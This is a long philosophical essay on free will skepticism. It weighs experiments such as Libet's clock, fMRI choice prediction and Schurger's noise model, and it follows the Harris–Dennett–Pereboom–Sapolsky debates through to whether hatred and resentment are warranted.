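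Free will skeptics do not deny that people can make choices, but a student who reads that free will is an illusion may conclude that she cannot. If she then cheats, she is acting on a misunderstanding of the skeptics' view. The essay *Don't Forget About Me*, on Naturalism.org, describes the students in the cheating studies as suffering from "demoralization by determinism", and the meta-analysis lends this some support. The texts slightly increased belief in fate as well as in scientific determinism, so some participants seem to have moved towards fatalism.

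The questionnaires have a similar problem. One asks whether people have "complete control over the decisions they make". A compatibilist who thinks murderers deserve prison could easily disagree, since nobody has complete control over anything. Nadelhoffer and colleagues pooled three of their studies and found that the statements against free will increased belief in scientific determinism almost twice as much as they reduced belief in free will. Perhaps some participants accepted that genes and environment determine what people do and saw no conflict with free will, as a compatibilist would.

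Monroe and colleagues found that people's moral judgments depend on whether they think a particular person had a choice, not on their general beliefs about free will. This fits P. F. Strawson's account of ordinary excuses, and it would explain why reading a page of Crick has so little effect. A reader can accept that free will is an illusion and still see that nobody forced the killer to attack his victim.

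### People who have doubted free will for years

A reading task lasts a few minutes, and its effect fades quickly. In the meta-analysis, belief in free will was 0.38 standard deviations lower when measured right after the reading, but only 0.21 lower when participants had done another task first. Philosophers like Pereboom and Caruso have held free will skepticism for decades. They have had time to notice that it doesn't imply fatalism, to find reasons for acting well that don't depend on desert, and to get used to thinking this way when they are angry. Spinoza expected the view to calm people only after that sort of practice.

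Because the experiments induce only a few minutes of doubt, they could overstate or understate the long-term effects. People may be tempted to cheat when they first encounter the idea that they lack free will, but lose the temptation once they have thought it through. Or a few minutes of doubt may have no effect, while a lifetime of it slowly weakens a person's sense of responsibility. Experimenters cannot randomly assign people to doubt free will for twenty years, so they cannot test the long-term effects this way.

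Researchers can also compare people by the beliefs they already hold. According to Why Evolution Is True's *New study* (2018), Damien Crone and Neil Levy noted that nearly all earlier studies had looked for momentary lapses after people read a text, and that they knew of only one that had compared settled beliefs with moral behavior. In four studies of their own, they found no sign that people who believe in free will behave better. These results are more relevant to convinced skeptics than experiments in which people read a page of Crick, but most people who score low on belief in free will are not convinced skeptics either. Even if convinced skeptics were unusually kind or selfish, they might have been so before they became skeptics.

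### Illusionism and its opposite

Smilansky set out his illusionism in 2000, before any of these experiments. One of his reasons for thinking people are better off with the illusion is close to what Vohs and Schooler tested. He argues that a man facing temptation has less reason to resist if he knows he can say afterwards that he could not have helped giving in. Smilansky also fears that without the illusion people would lose their pride in their achievements.

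The cheating studies at first seemed to show the danger he had described, but they no longer support him. Crone and Levy's results also count against him, although the link between belief in free will and helping counts slightly in his favor. He can fairly reply that he was predicting what would happen if people really lost their belief in free will, which is very different from scoring slightly lower on a questionnaire. But his prediction then rests on his view of human nature, with too little experimental evidence to justify keeping skepticism from the public for fear of its effects.

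Nadelhoffer defends the opposite view, which he calls disillusionism. He argues that we would be better off without the belief in free will, because it encourages people to think that everyone gets what they deserve. People who think this may want harsher punishments and feel less sympathy for the poor.

The correlations fit this view fairly well. People who believe more strongly in free will tend to be more retributive, to think the world is just, and to blame victims for their own suffering. But Nadelhoffer, too, needs to show that losing the belief would change people, because those who now doubt free will may already have been less inclined to punish before they doubted it. The experiments on punishment provide little evidence of such a change.

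## The naturalist case of Harris, Coyne and Sapolsky, from 2012

The best-known recent arguments against free will come from scientists writing for the general public. Sam Harris, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, published a short book called *Free Will* in 2012. Jerry Coyne defended the same view in newspapers and on his website, and Robert Sapolsky followed in 2023 with *Determined*. All three argue from naturalism, the view that people are wholly part of nature and have no soul that could act on the brain from outside. Harris and Coyne also appealed to experiments in which brain activity seemed to determine people's choices before they were aware of making them.

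### Libet's clock

Benjamin Libet ran the most famous of these experiments in San Francisco, reported in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983). It had six subjects, all students, though one student's recordings were of little use. The students watched a spot of light circle a clock face once every 2.56 seconds. After the first full turn, they flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever they felt like it, then reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Meanwhile, electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that precedes voluntary movements. It is hard to see in a single recording, so Libet averaged the recordings of 40 movements at a time.

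When the students said they had not planned any of the movements, the readiness potential began about 350 milliseconds before the average time at which they reported wanting to move, which was about 200 milliseconds before the movement. When they had planned some of the movements, the gap between the readiness potential and the reported wish to move was about 800 milliseconds. Libet also checked how accurately the students could time an experience by giving them faint pulses on the hand at moments they could not predict. Correcting for their errors made the gap slightly longer.

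Libet concluded that the brain can start a voluntary act before the person is aware of deciding to act, but not that we lack free will. He found that people could still stop a movement in the last 100 to 200 milliseconds before it, and he suggested that conscious will works by permitting or vetoing what the brain has started. *Free will beyond confusion* (2026) also stresses that a movement need not follow once the brain has begun to prepare it. A skeptic can answer that a veto presumably has earlier causes in the brain too.

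The philosopher Alfred Mele objects that the readiness potential may reflect an urge or preparation to move rather than a decision. Libet's method could not distinguish these, because his computer stored the voltage only when a muscle moved and would have missed any similar build-up that no movement followed. *The performance of mind* (2026) adds that the students had consciously decided to flex their hands when they agreed to do the task. They only had to choose when, and they had no reason to prefer one moment to another.

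### Predicting a button press

In 2008 Chun Siong Soon and colleagues asked people in a brain scanner to press a button with either their left or right index finger, whenever they liked. They trained a computer program on scans from some of the presses to recognize the brain activity that tended to come before each choice, then tested it on the rest. According to *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, the program could predict the choice with 55 to 60 percent accuracy up to seven seconds before people said they were aware of making it. Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner.

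Harris concluded from such experiments that before you are aware of what you will do next, your brain "has already determined what you will do". But the scans did not show that the brain had settled the choice seven seconds earlier, because the program predicted the presses only slightly better than a coin toss, which would be right half the time. The program may have detected a slight leaning towards one hand that people could still go against.

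*Predeliberation activity in prefrontal cortex and striatum* points out that the choice of hand also made no difference to anything. People deserve blame, if they ever do, for choices that matter. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019) compared the two kinds of choice by having eighteen people choose between charities. Some choices affected which charity would receive more money, and others made no difference. A clear readiness potential came before the choices that made no difference, but the researchers found no significant one before the choices that mattered. Their first analysis was inconclusive about whether it was entirely absent before those choices.

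### Noise that looks like a decision

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that the early part of the readiness potential may not be preparation for movement. Brain activity rises and falls all the time. They suggested that when people have to move but have no reason to choose a particular moment, they move when a random rise carries the activity over a threshold.

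Let *x* be the level of activity. In each short interval Δt, *x* changes by (*I* − *kx*)Δt plus a random amount. Here *I* is a constant push towards moving, which comes from the instruction to move at some point, and *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away. Without the random part, *x* would level off at *I*/*k*, which is below the threshold, and the person would never move.

In the model, the gradual build-up results from averaging. Suppose many gamblers bet a dollar at a time on a fair coin, and each stops when he is ten dollars ahead. If we line up their records at the moment they stopped and average them backwards from there, their winnings climb steadily towards ten dollars. The average climbs only because we chose records that end at ten dollars. No gambler had decided twenty tosses earlier to stop at that moment. Libet lined up his recordings in a similar way, at the moment of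 movement.

Schurger and his colleagues chose the numbers in their model to fit how long people waited before moving. With the same numbers, the model also closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential. If activity drifts up and down all the time, people should respond fastest when it happens to be near the threshold already. To test this prediction, the researchers had people do Libet's task again, but with clicks at random moments that told them to press the button at once. In the 14 people whose readiness potential they could measure, the voltage had drifted further in the half-second before the click when the response was fast than when it was slow. This drift could not have been preparation for the click, because people did not know when it was coming.

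In *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023) say the evidence for random fluctuations is so far only indirect. In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) argue that the early readiness potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move, but say its role in starting an action is still contested.

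If Schurger is right, Libet did not discover an early unconscious decision, but this does not give anyone free will. A person whose hand moves when random activity crosses a threshold has no more control over the timing than a person whose brain settled it in advance. The activity may also be random only in the sense that we can't trace its causes.

The main philosophical arguments for skepticism do not depend on Libet's results. Pereboom's Professor Plum consciously thinks about whether to kill Ms. White before he decides to do it. Strawson's regress starts from actions that people perform for reasons, and the luck Levy describes can affect a choice that someone has thought about for a year. If neuroscientists proved that every action begins with a conscious decision, these philosophers would ask what caused the decision. Libet's work matters more to people who deny free will because they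 think conscious intentions never cause our actions, but an experiment on flexing a wrist is weak support for such a general claim.

### Harris on thoughts that simply appear

Harris's argument in *Free Will* would also hold without the experiments. He says that either earlier causes determine our will or chance produces it, and that we are not responsible in either case. This is hard incompatibilism in brief, but it leaves out agent causation and includes little explanation of why determinism should remove responsibility.

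Harris's more original argument is from introspection. He says he did not consciously choose coffee over tea one morning, because events in his brain that he could not inspect or influence determined the choice. He also says he does not know what he will think next until he thinks it. A person can throw out all the sweets in the house to avoid eating them later, but Harris says she cannot know why she was able to do this today and not yesterday. Spinoza thought we feel free because we do not notice the causes of our desires. Harris goes further and claims that if we pay close attention, we do not even feel free.

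Harris is right that we cannot choose a thought before it occurs to us, since we would already have to be thinking of it to choose it. But the same would be true of an immaterial soul or a person with the power of agent causation, so this cannot show that we lack a kind of control that they would have. The observation is better evidence against the naive belief that we consciously author each of our thoughts.

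Magnus Vinding agrees with Harris that people are purely physical and does not defend free will, but in *Better Will* (2025) he accuses Harris of choosing examples that make people look more helpless than they are. Harris compares us to puppets, clockwork and weather, none of which can plan or respond to reasons. Someone who spends months on a decision may write down her reasons and know very well why she made it. She cannot choose each thought in advance, but she can sit down to think about a certain subject, and she can avoid wanting a second drink by refusing the first.

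Vinding also rewrites the dilemma. The phrase "prior causes" sounds like something outside us, but these causes include our own reflections, attitudes and deliberations. If we name these in the dilemma instead, it becomes less obvious that we are not responsible for the result. Vinding also notes that in a 2024 interview Sam Harris discussed what Kamala Harris could have done differently in her presidential campaign, although he calls such talk empty in his book.

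These are fair corrections, but a skeptic about basic desert can accept all of them. Harris discusses two murderers and says that if he changed places with one of them, atom for atom, he would be that man, with no extra part of himself that could resist the impulse to kill. Vinding answers that if he changed places with a saint, he would have a part that resists. This is true and makes Harris's picture of people less gloomy, but neither the murderer nor the saint chose to be who he is. Harris's argument is then about constitutive luck, and compatibilists can reply to it as they do to Strawson and Levy.

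### Coyne's rewound tape

In a USA Today column in January 2012, Coyne proposed what he called a practical test of free will. By this test, you have free will if you could have chosen differently were your life rewound to the moment of a decision, with every molecule in the universe as it was. In a 2014 essay for the website Edge, Coyne gave two reasons for thinking that we never could have. He argued that scientists have found no sign of a mind separate from the brain, which obeys the laws of physics, and that brain scans can often predict a choice seconds before the person is aware of making it. The second reason overstates what the scans show, since their predictions were only 60 percent accurate.

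Coyne has called himself a hard determinist, but he makes an exception for any undetermined quantum events in his neurons, so "naturalism" describes his position more accurately than "determinism". In the Edge essay, he urges compatibilists to stop inventing new kinds of free will and instead persuade the public of materialism and naturalism.

The same exception is a problem for Coyne's test, because if a quantum event made you choose differently when the tape was rewound, he agrees that this chance would not make you free. Van Inwagen used the same thought experiment to show that undetermined choices look like luck. Coyne's test can therefore show at most that someone is not free, and a compatibilist will deny even that.

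Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who trained as a biologist, replied on his blog Rationally Speaking that nobody can run the test. He argued that Coyne's position is metaphysics, not science, since scientific hypotheses have to be testable. He added that Coyne has to assume that the known laws of physics cover every cause, and that nothing really new emerges in systems as complicated as brains. Pigliucci claimed only that Coyne had not established these assumptions, not that they are false.

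Pigliucci is too strict about the test. Nobody can go back and drop a cup that stayed on the table yesterday, but we have good scientific reasons to think it would have fallen. If physicists had good evidence that deterministic laws govern the brain, Coyne would have equally good reasons to say how the tape would run. But he would have shown only that determinism is true, and compatibilists accept that it may be. He would still need to argue that responsibility requires the tape to come out differently, which no experiment could show.

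Coyne says compatibilists play a semantic game. They admit that a person who ordered strawberry ice cream could not have ordered vanilla, but call her free because nobody held a gun to her head. He answers that the electrical signals in her brain are the gun. But a gun makes someone do what she does not want, while these signals are part of her wanting strawberry. D'Holbach blurred the same difference when he compared Socrates's respect for the law to chains.

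Coyne rejects free will and proposes that we drop the idea of moral responsibility. We would still call a person responsible for an act, but only in the sense that he did it. The psychologist Paul Bloom had argued that a Mafia hit man is more morally responsible than a psychopath because he can reason about what he does. Coyne denies this in *Paul Bloom claims that we're not biochemical puppets because we can reason* (Why Evolution Is True, 2014). He replies that reasoning is a program that evolution installed in us, and that nobody chooses how well it runs. In his view, courts should treat offenders differently only because some are easier to reform, more likely to offend again or more useful to punish as a warning to others.

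Coyne thinks that once we drop moral responsibility, we are free to judge acts by whether their consequences are good or bad for society. Denying free will may allow this but doesn't require it, and Caruso's virtue ethics is one alternative. Coyne's proposal also faces an objection raised against Bentham, that it could justify framing an innocent person. He therefore needs some limit, such as the one Pereboom takes from the right of self-defense.

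Vinding makes a related point about Harris, who also judges acts by their effects on well-being. Someone who already judges acts this way will oppose pointless suffering whether or not criminals have free will. Skepticism makes the greatest difference to those who think that people can deserve to suffer.

### Dennett against Harris

Dennett, a friend of Harris, reviewed *Free Will* in 2014, and an Italian journal printed the review in 2017. In *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"*, Dennett (2017) calls the book "a veritable museum of mistakes" but considers it valuable because many scientists make the same ones. He agrees with Harris that we have no immaterial soul, that nobody is responsible in an absolute sense, and that American punishment is barbaric. But he thinks Harris attacks an incoherent idea of free will that careful compatibilists gave up long ago. He would correct the idea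 rather than conclude that free will doesn't exist, just as people corrected their idea of the sun when they learned that it does not go around the earth.

Harris (2014) replies in *The Marionette's Lament* with his own analogy. He imagines that nearly everyone believes in the lost kingdom of Atlantis, and some philosophers announce that it is real because it is Sicily. Sicily fits some of the stories, but people care about Atlantis because an advanced civilization supposedly sank beneath the sea there, which never happened to Sicily. Harris thinks compatibilists have likewise changed the subject. Most people feel that they could have done otherwise and that they are the conscious source of their thoughts, but Dennett uses "free will" to mean something else.

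The better comparison depends partly on what people mean by free will. Dennett cites a 2005 survey by Eddy Nahmias and colleagues in which 60 to 80 percent of participants gave answers that fit compatibilism. Harris doubts that the participants understood determinism, and says the researchers worried about this too. Lam and Yeung's larger review gives Dennett some support, but it left open whether people think determinism would rule out free will, so neither man can claim that the public agrees with him.

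They also disagree about what it means to say that someone could have done otherwise. The philosopher J. L. Austin described missing a short putt that he was sure he could have holed, with conditions exactly as they were. Dennett thinks Austin was wrong to hold the conditions fixed. To find out whether a golfer can hole such putts, we watch him try many similar ones, with slight changes in the wind and the grass. We would learn nothing about his ability by replaying the same putt. Similarly, a car moving at 60 miles an hour can also do 80, though not while the driver's foot stays where it is.

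Dennett applies this to self-control. A bridge player who thoughtlessly plays her ace could have played her six, because she would have if she had noticed a reason to, whereas a doll built to always play the highest card could not. He thinks that normal adults have this flexibility and infants do not, and that people acquire it gradually with the help of others, the way they learn to read. We can't change how the brain works at the moment it produces a choice, but we can prepare for the choice earlier. A tennis player has no time to think about how to return a fast serve, but she still controls her strokes because she has practised them. Dennett concludes that people can be partly responsible for their characters, and so for what they do.

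Harris accepts nearly all the facts in this account. He agrees that people can plan, improve themselves and respond to reasons, and that we should treat people with these abilities differently from people without them. But he insists that it also matters whether Austin could have holed *that* putt. With every atom in the same place, Austin would miss it a trillion times. If he missed because he did not try hard enough, whatever would have made him try harder was also absent. Telling him that he should have holed it makes sense as a way of getting him to concentrate next time, but not as a judgment on what he did.

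Harris adds that if we blame people to improve them, it is odd that we blame more capable people more for a lapse, since the blame may do them less good. Tiger Woods is so good that when he misses a three-foot putt, we are especially inclined to say he should have made it. But he has less to gain from hearing this than an average golfer does. Dennett could answer that the practice of blame has to do good as a whole, not in each case.

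Harris also asks where self-control comes from. A small child does nothing to bring about her first bit of self-control, and everything she later does with it follows from that beginning and from what happens to her. This is a version of Strawson's regress, which Dennett expects. He grants that nobody can be the original cause of himself, but denies that responsibility requires anyone to be.

Dennett has a good objection to the puppet strings on the cover of Harris's book. A puppeteer watches the puppet and adjusts the strings to get what he wants, but most of the causes of our choices have no goals. Someone who sees a ripe apple and picks it is using information from the world to control himself. Harris replies that he meant only that chance and necessity move us, not that a person controls us. But the image is much less persuasive without a puppeteer. Pereboom's four cases support Harris's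 point better, because they include an argument that removing the manipulators makes no difference to moral responsibility.

### What Pereboom thinks is in dispute

In *Response to Daniel Dennett on Free Will Skepticism*, Pereboom (2017) agrees with Dennett that determined people could shape, control and cause their actions in many ways. If accepting this is enough to make someone a compatibilist, he says, then he is one, Harris probably is too, and after 25 years of work on the subject he can think of no clear example of anyone who is not. He says he and Dennett disagree about whether determined people would have the control needed to deserve blame, especially in the basic sense.

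To show why Dennett's kind of ability may not be enough, Pereboom returns to the version of his story in which neuroscientists press a button and Plum murders White. Plum has a general ability to refrain from killing, as Dennett requires, and often uses it. But Pereboom expects many people to say that Plum could not have *used* that ability on this occasion, with the button pressed, and therefore does not deserve blame. Dennett can reply that the button is a special case because someone pressed it, which brings them back to the argument over manipulation.

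Pereboom also asks Dennett what the word "deserved" adds if punishing people is justified only because the practice does good, since punishments then seem to be incentives. Dennett's comparison with sport gives the word some content, because the rules limit whom a referee may penalize, but this is not the basic desert that Pereboom and Harris deny. Much of the quarrel between Dennett and Harris was about whether to use the words "free will" for abilities that both believe in. Harris came closest to Pereboom's issue when he complained that Dennett seemed to think some people might deserve punishment apart from any good it would do.

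### Sapolsky's chain of causes

In *Determined*, Sapolsky traces a person's behavior back to the hormones in her blood that morning, past traumas, childhood, life in the womb, genes, and even whether her ancestors were farmers or herders. He argues that no single science disproves free will, but that all of them together rule it out. He challenges anyone who disagrees to find a neuron whose activity does not depend on its biological past.

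Libet's experiments on the last second before an act play little part in Sapolsky's argument, which concerns everything that came before that second. According to Rome (2025), in *Do We Have Free Will?*, Sapolsky concedes that such experiments show only that some measures of brain activity are "moderately predictive" of behavior in rather artificial conditions.

In a review of *Determined*, Fischer praises the book's summaries of the science but finds no argument in it against compatibilism. By demanding a neuron that acts without a cause, Sapolsky defines free will as impossible in a deterministic world. Fischer points out that such a neuron would not give anyone control, because its action would be random. Sapolsky calls himself a hard incompatibilist but, according to Fischer, does not discuss libertarian theories like Robert Kane's.

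Scientists also disagree about whether determinism is true. In *Free Agents*, published in the same year, the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell argues that the brain is not deterministic and that free will is an evolved biological function. Fischer therefore regards determinism as an open scientific question. But even if Sapolsky is right about determinism, Fischer sees no reason why it would rule out the ability to respond to reasons, which he thinks responsibility requires.

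One of Sapolsky's arguments does try to connect causes with blame. People once held those with epilepsy or schizophrenia responsible for their symptoms, and stopped when scientists found the causes. Sapolsky expects the same to happen with all behavior as we learn more, and thinks we should stop blaming people now. Fischer calls this "a hasty generalization of monumental proportions". A seizure bypasses a person's judgment about what to do, and schizophrenia can distort that judgment. We excuse people because the causes we found have these effects, and the causes of an ordinary theft may not. To support the generalization, Sapolsky needs to show that the thief lacks the control that a person having a seizure lacks, or some other kind of control that matters equally. A list of causes, however long, does not show this. Pereboom tries to show it with his four cases.

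Sapolsky gives the example of a graduation ceremony where a man collects garbage behind the happy families. Sapolsky says that if this man and a graduate had swapped genes, wombs and childhoods, they would have changed places. Fischer replies that this only illustrates determinism, and that we should ask whether each man acted freely in the life he actually had. He also doubts that the garbage collector would still be the same person with another man's genes and past.

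The example is persuasive because we feel it is unfair for one of them to have so much more than the other because of things neither controlled. Fischer passes over this moral point. It is a serious one, and Caruso relies on it in defending Levy, but it does not depend on neuroscience or even determinism. It is also easier to accept about jobs and money than about crimes. Someone can think the garbage collector deserved a better start and still blame him if he beats his wife.

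Describing the causes of our choices in detail can change how people feel about the argument. Philosophers often just suppose that something determines our choices, without saying what. Fischer admits that a reader who learns the causes one after another may begin to feel helpless, as if currents were carrying her along on a raft. He suspects that this feeling comes from how Sapolsky presents the facts and is no reason to deny responsibility. He may be dismissing it too quickly, because we also notice the causes of a man's violence only when someone describes them, and sometimes they should soften our judgment. The science is most useful for particular questions. It can show that a certain kind of abuse damages self-control, or which programs prevent violence, and even a retributivist needs to know that.

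Sapolsky favors replacing punishment with something like Pereboom's quarantine. He admires Norway's treatment of Anders Breivik, who murdered 69 people, most of them teenagers, at and around a summer camp in 2011. Breivik was sentenced to 21 years and has three rooms, a treadmill and a games console. Fischer asks why someone with Sapolsky's views should want to hold Breivik for 21 years if he stops being dangerous sooner. Norwegian courts can extend such a sentence for as long as the prisoner remains a danger, which fits the quarantine model. But the court also set a minimum of ten years. If Breivik became harmless before then, Sapolsky would have to justify continuing to hold him by the effect on other people.

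## Whether blame and hatred lose their grounds

Someone could agree with Sapolsky that Norway should hold Breivik only while he is dangerous, and still hate Breivik. But in his reply to Dennett, Sam Harris says the most important consequence of incompatibilism is that it "renders hatred patently irrational (while leaving love unscathed)".

Harris and his followers tend to make three claims: that hatred is never warranted, that people who accept this will hate less, and that it would be better if they did. Each claim needs its own support. For example, a woman may know that her jealousy of her husband's first wife is unreasonable and still feel it. And reading Harris might make people hate less even if his argument is bad, as a placebo can relieve pain.

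### The argument against hatred

Many emotions are based on beliefs. If you are afraid of a dog, you believe it is dangerous, and if the dog is harmless, your fear is unwarranted, even if you can't help it. Harris applies the same reasoning to hatred.

1. To hate or resent someone for a wrong is to see him as the true source of it.
2. Nobody is the true source of what he does.
3. So hatred and resentment always rest on a false belief, and they are never warranted.

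Harris writes that ordinary people want to feel justified in hating evildoers and in seeing them as "the ultimate cause of their evil". Once we completely understand how a psychopath came to be one, he says, hating him is natural but not rational. We may still lock him up, but Harris thinks compassion for him could be rational, as it could be for the six-year-old boy who grew up to be the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer.

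Jerry Coyne quoted an earlier version of this passage with approval in 2012, and he says much the same about blame. In his Edge essay, he argued that someone who murders because of an abusive childhood had exactly as much choice as someone who murders because of a mental disorder. He concluded that everyone deserves the leniency that courts now reserve for people who cannot choose between right and wrong.

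*Denying Free Will Promotes Relativism*, an attack on Coyne in First Things, quotes him as saying that "by losing free will we gain empathy", because we realize that Bernie Madoff and Nelson Mandela are both victims of circumstance. If this is a reason to think less badly of Madoff, who ran an enormous fraud, it seems to be a reason to think less well of Mandela too.

Strawson, Levy and Pereboom all argue for something like the second premise. Harris supports the first premise, which is about what hatred and resentment involve, mainly with examples in which these feelings seem to fade as we learn about causes.

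### Killers with tumors

In *Free Will*, Harris describes five killings. A four-year-old playing with his father's loaded gun kills a young woman. A twelve-year-old who has suffered constant abuse shoots a young woman on purpose because she was teasing him. A 25-year-old man, also abused as a child, shoots his girlfriend for leaving him. Another 25-year-old man, who had wonderful parents, shoots a stranger for the fun of it. The fifth killer is just like the fourth, except that a scan shows a golf-ball-sized tumor in a part of his brain that helps control impulses.

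Most people blame the man who killed for fun more than any of the others until they hear about the tumor. Harris argues in *There is No Free Will* that they would also excuse him without a tumor if they understood his brain well enough, because genes and changing brain states supply "the exact same exculpatory logic as a tumor".

Harris also uses the real case of Charles Whitman, which Mike Shore retells in *Against Free Will*. On August 1, 1966, Whitman stabbed his mother and his wife to death. He then climbed a tower at the University of Texas and fired at people for 96 minutes, killing 14 and wounding 31, before the police shot him. He had left a note describing headaches and violent impulses and asking for an autopsy, which revealed a brain tumor. Shore says that the tumor pressed on the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, and that many people feel much less indignant once they learn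 of it.

Whitman is a weaker example than Harris's imaginary killer. A commission appointed by the governor of Texas found that the tumor could conceivably have contributed to what Whitman did, but that nobody could clearly establish that it had. Whitman also planned the attack, buying guns and packing supplies. Evolve's *Determinism and Free Will*, a reply to Shore, doubts that Whitman was obviously out of control. If people still feel less indignant because of the tumor, they may be accepting a physical cause as an excuse without asking what it did.

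Harris thinks a tumor excuses a killer because it is a cause he did not choose. But tumors also damage people's abilities. In Scientific American's *Will This Post Make Sam Harris Change His Mind About Free Will?*, the science writer John Horgan points out that a man with such a tumor lacks choices that Horgan has. Fischer answered Sapolsky's point about epilepsy in a similar way.

A tumor may also soften hatred because we can pity the gentler man the killer was before it grew, and hope that surgery might bring him back. If a man has been cruel all his life, there is no gentler earlier self to pity. Harris could reply by describing a killer who has had his tumor since birth. Many of us would still pity him, which gives Harris some support, though we would probably also assume that the tumor had damaged his self-control. To test Harris's explanation, we would have to imagine a tumor that made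 the man enjoy killing but left him as able to reason and restrain himself as anyone else. Opinions about him would probably divide as they do about Pereboom's Professor Plum.

### The man and the bear

Harris says we should see "moral monsters" as we see grizzly bears, sharks and hurricanes, which we do not expect to act otherwise. Shore reports that Harris applies this to Jozef Nabel, a Holocaust survivor and the father-in-law of the writer Jared Diamond. After the war, Nabel tracked down the man responsible for murdering his family and confronted him with a loaded gun, but handed him over to the police. The man was free a year later, and Nabel regretted that decision for the remaining 60 years of his life.

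Harris asks how Nabel would have felt if a wild bear had killed his family. His grief would have been just as great, and he might have wanted someone to shoot the bear before it killed again. But he would not have spent 60 years wishing he had taken revenge on it.

This is very plausible, but the bear differs from the murderer in more than lacking free will. It does not despise the people it kills or know that killing them is wrong. P. F. Strawson thought that resentment responds to ill will, which on his account is why nobody resents a bear. A fairer comparison would keep the murderer's contempt for his victims and change only what Nabel believes about its causes. If a philosopher had convinced Nabel that the murderer's genes and upbringing made his contempt inevitable, it is much less obvious that Nabel would have stopped hating him.

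The reply to Shore points out that the Nazis also compared human beings to other parts of nature, calling Jews rats, poisonous mushrooms and diseases to encourage hatred. Harris hopes that the comparison will make us protect ourselves without malice, but people show rats little compassion.

### What anger takes for granted

Pereboom's (2009) version of the argument, in *Free Will, Love, and Anger*, concerns anger, not hatred. He uses "moral anger" to cover both resentment and indignation. He thinks moral anger presupposes that its target deserves it in the basic sense, so if nobody deserves anything in that sense, moral anger is irrational. Other kinds of anger do not presuppose this. People get angry at machines that break down and at players who perform badly without thinking that either has done wrong.

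Pereboom points out that when people express moral anger, they usually hurt someone and often mean to. They need a justification for this, and the usual one is that the person deserved it. He suspects that people keep believing in desert partly because they enjoy being angry and want to feel entitled to it.

Pamela Hieronymi denies that anger depends on such beliefs. Reviewing Pereboom's 2021 book *Wrongdoing and the Moral Emotions* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she describes a chauvinist who complains about having to "lower our standards" to promote women as often as men. He does not see that he would only be applying the standards he already applies to men. Hieronymi resents him, but she does not think he could avoid his attitude, because his self-esteem depends on it and he could not imagine changing it. In her view, to resent him is simply to register his disrespect. We have reason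 to distrust an unreliable person even if he cannot help being unreliable, and she thinks we can likewise have reason to resent someone who cannot help being disrespectful.

The example is convincing evidence against the view that we resent only what people could have avoided. But if resentment only registers disrespect, we should resent equally disrespectful people equally, however they came to be that way. Mele's Sally, the kind woman whose values psychologists replaced overnight with a killer's, is a problem for this view. When she wakes up, she cares as little about her neighbor as Chuck does about his victims, yet most of us do not feel the same way about her. Hieronymi could answer that we are still thinking of the old Sally, or that we ought to resent the new one. If neither answer works, resentment seems to depend also on where a person's attitudes came from, as Pereboom's argument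 requires.

Pereboom accepts that some moral anger may not involve a belief in basic desert. According to Hieronymi, his only argument against such anger is practical: it tends to make things worse, and we can train ourselves out of it. So if she is right about resentment, free will skepticism removes a reason for wanting the chauvinist to suffer, but it does not show that resenting him is a mistake.

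### What hatred takes for granted

Hatred may depend even less than resentment on beliefs about free will. In his *Rhetoric*, Aristotle observed that we are angry with particular people for what they have done, whereas we can hate whole classes of people, such as thieves, and individuals who have done nothing to us. He added that an angry person wants the other to suffer in return, but someone who hates wants the other not to exist.

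If this is right, the first premise fits anger better than hatred. Wanting to make someone suffer in return seems to presuppose that he owes something for what he did, but wishing he did not exist requires only that we find him vile. Priestley said he could love a person's good disposition whatever had caused it, and it seems we could equally hate a bad one.

Racial hatred is a clear counterexample to Shore's claim that hating people depends on assuming they could have done otherwise, as the reply to Shore argues. Racists know that nobody chooses their skin color, and they hate people for it anyway.

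A defender of Shore could say that racists rarely hate people for their skin color alone, and also accuse them of being lazy or greedy, or of plotting against them. The Nazis called Jews vermin but also accused them of conspiring to start wars. Pereboom similarly thinks that the anger behind ethnic conflicts often comes partly from a belief that the other group deserves blame for some atrocity. Free will skepticism could weaken the part of racial hatred that rests on blame, but not the belief that the hated group is inferior by nature. It might even help a racist argue that the group can never change.

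Shore notes that people also say they hate bad weather, but he sets this aside because it is not hatred in the deep sense. He could set racial hatred aside too, by defining deep hatred as the kind that assumes free will. The first premise would then be true by definition, but the conclusion would no longer cover much of what makes hatred dangerous. Racial hatred is unwarranted, but we can show this without mentioning free will, because people of other races do not have the faults racists attribute to them.

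### Sorrow and protest

Pereboom does not want people to become indifferent when someone wrongs them. If Peter hits Anna, she can be hurt, shocked and sad about what he did, and worried that he will do it again. Pereboom describes parents whose son injured a pedestrian while driving drunk. They may be intensely sad without being angry, and Pereboom thinks telling their son how sad they are can change his behavior at least as well as shouting at him.

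The philosopher George Sher found this picture strange because people in Pereboom's world seem to care about wrongdoing only for what it means for the future, whereas for most of us it matters in itself. Pereboom answers that sorrow is about what has already happened. He can also accept much of what Sher means by blame, which is mainly believing that someone acted badly and wishing that he had not. Skeptics can also blame people in T. M. Scanlon's sense, which is to judge that someone's attitudes have damaged your relationship and to change how you treat him accordingly. If Anna trusts Peter less because he has shown he can be violent, she needs only evidence about what he is like.

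In his 2021 book, Pereboom adds a stance of moral protest, which means opposing someone because he has acted wrongly or is disposed to, with the aim of changing him or the society around him. Such protest can be confrontational but need not involve anger, and Pereboom cites Mahatma Gandhi and Martin Luther King Jr. as people who protested without it. When people must defend themselves against danger, he allows a "measured aggressive stance" that does not assume the attacker deserves to be hurt.

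Hieronymi objects that protest has a purpose and resentment does not. She is proud of her teenagers, and her pride builds their self-esteem, but that isn't why she is proud of them. Similarly, she would go on resenting the chauvinist even if she decided that protesting would do more harm than good. This shows that protest differs from resentment, which Pereboom can accept because he offers protest as a replacement for resentment. The harder question for him is whether someone who protests only to improve others is treating them as projects, which is close to Strawson's objective attitude. He can reply that protesters also give wrongdoers reasons and listen to their answers, as people do when they take one another seriously.

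### Guilt and forgiveness

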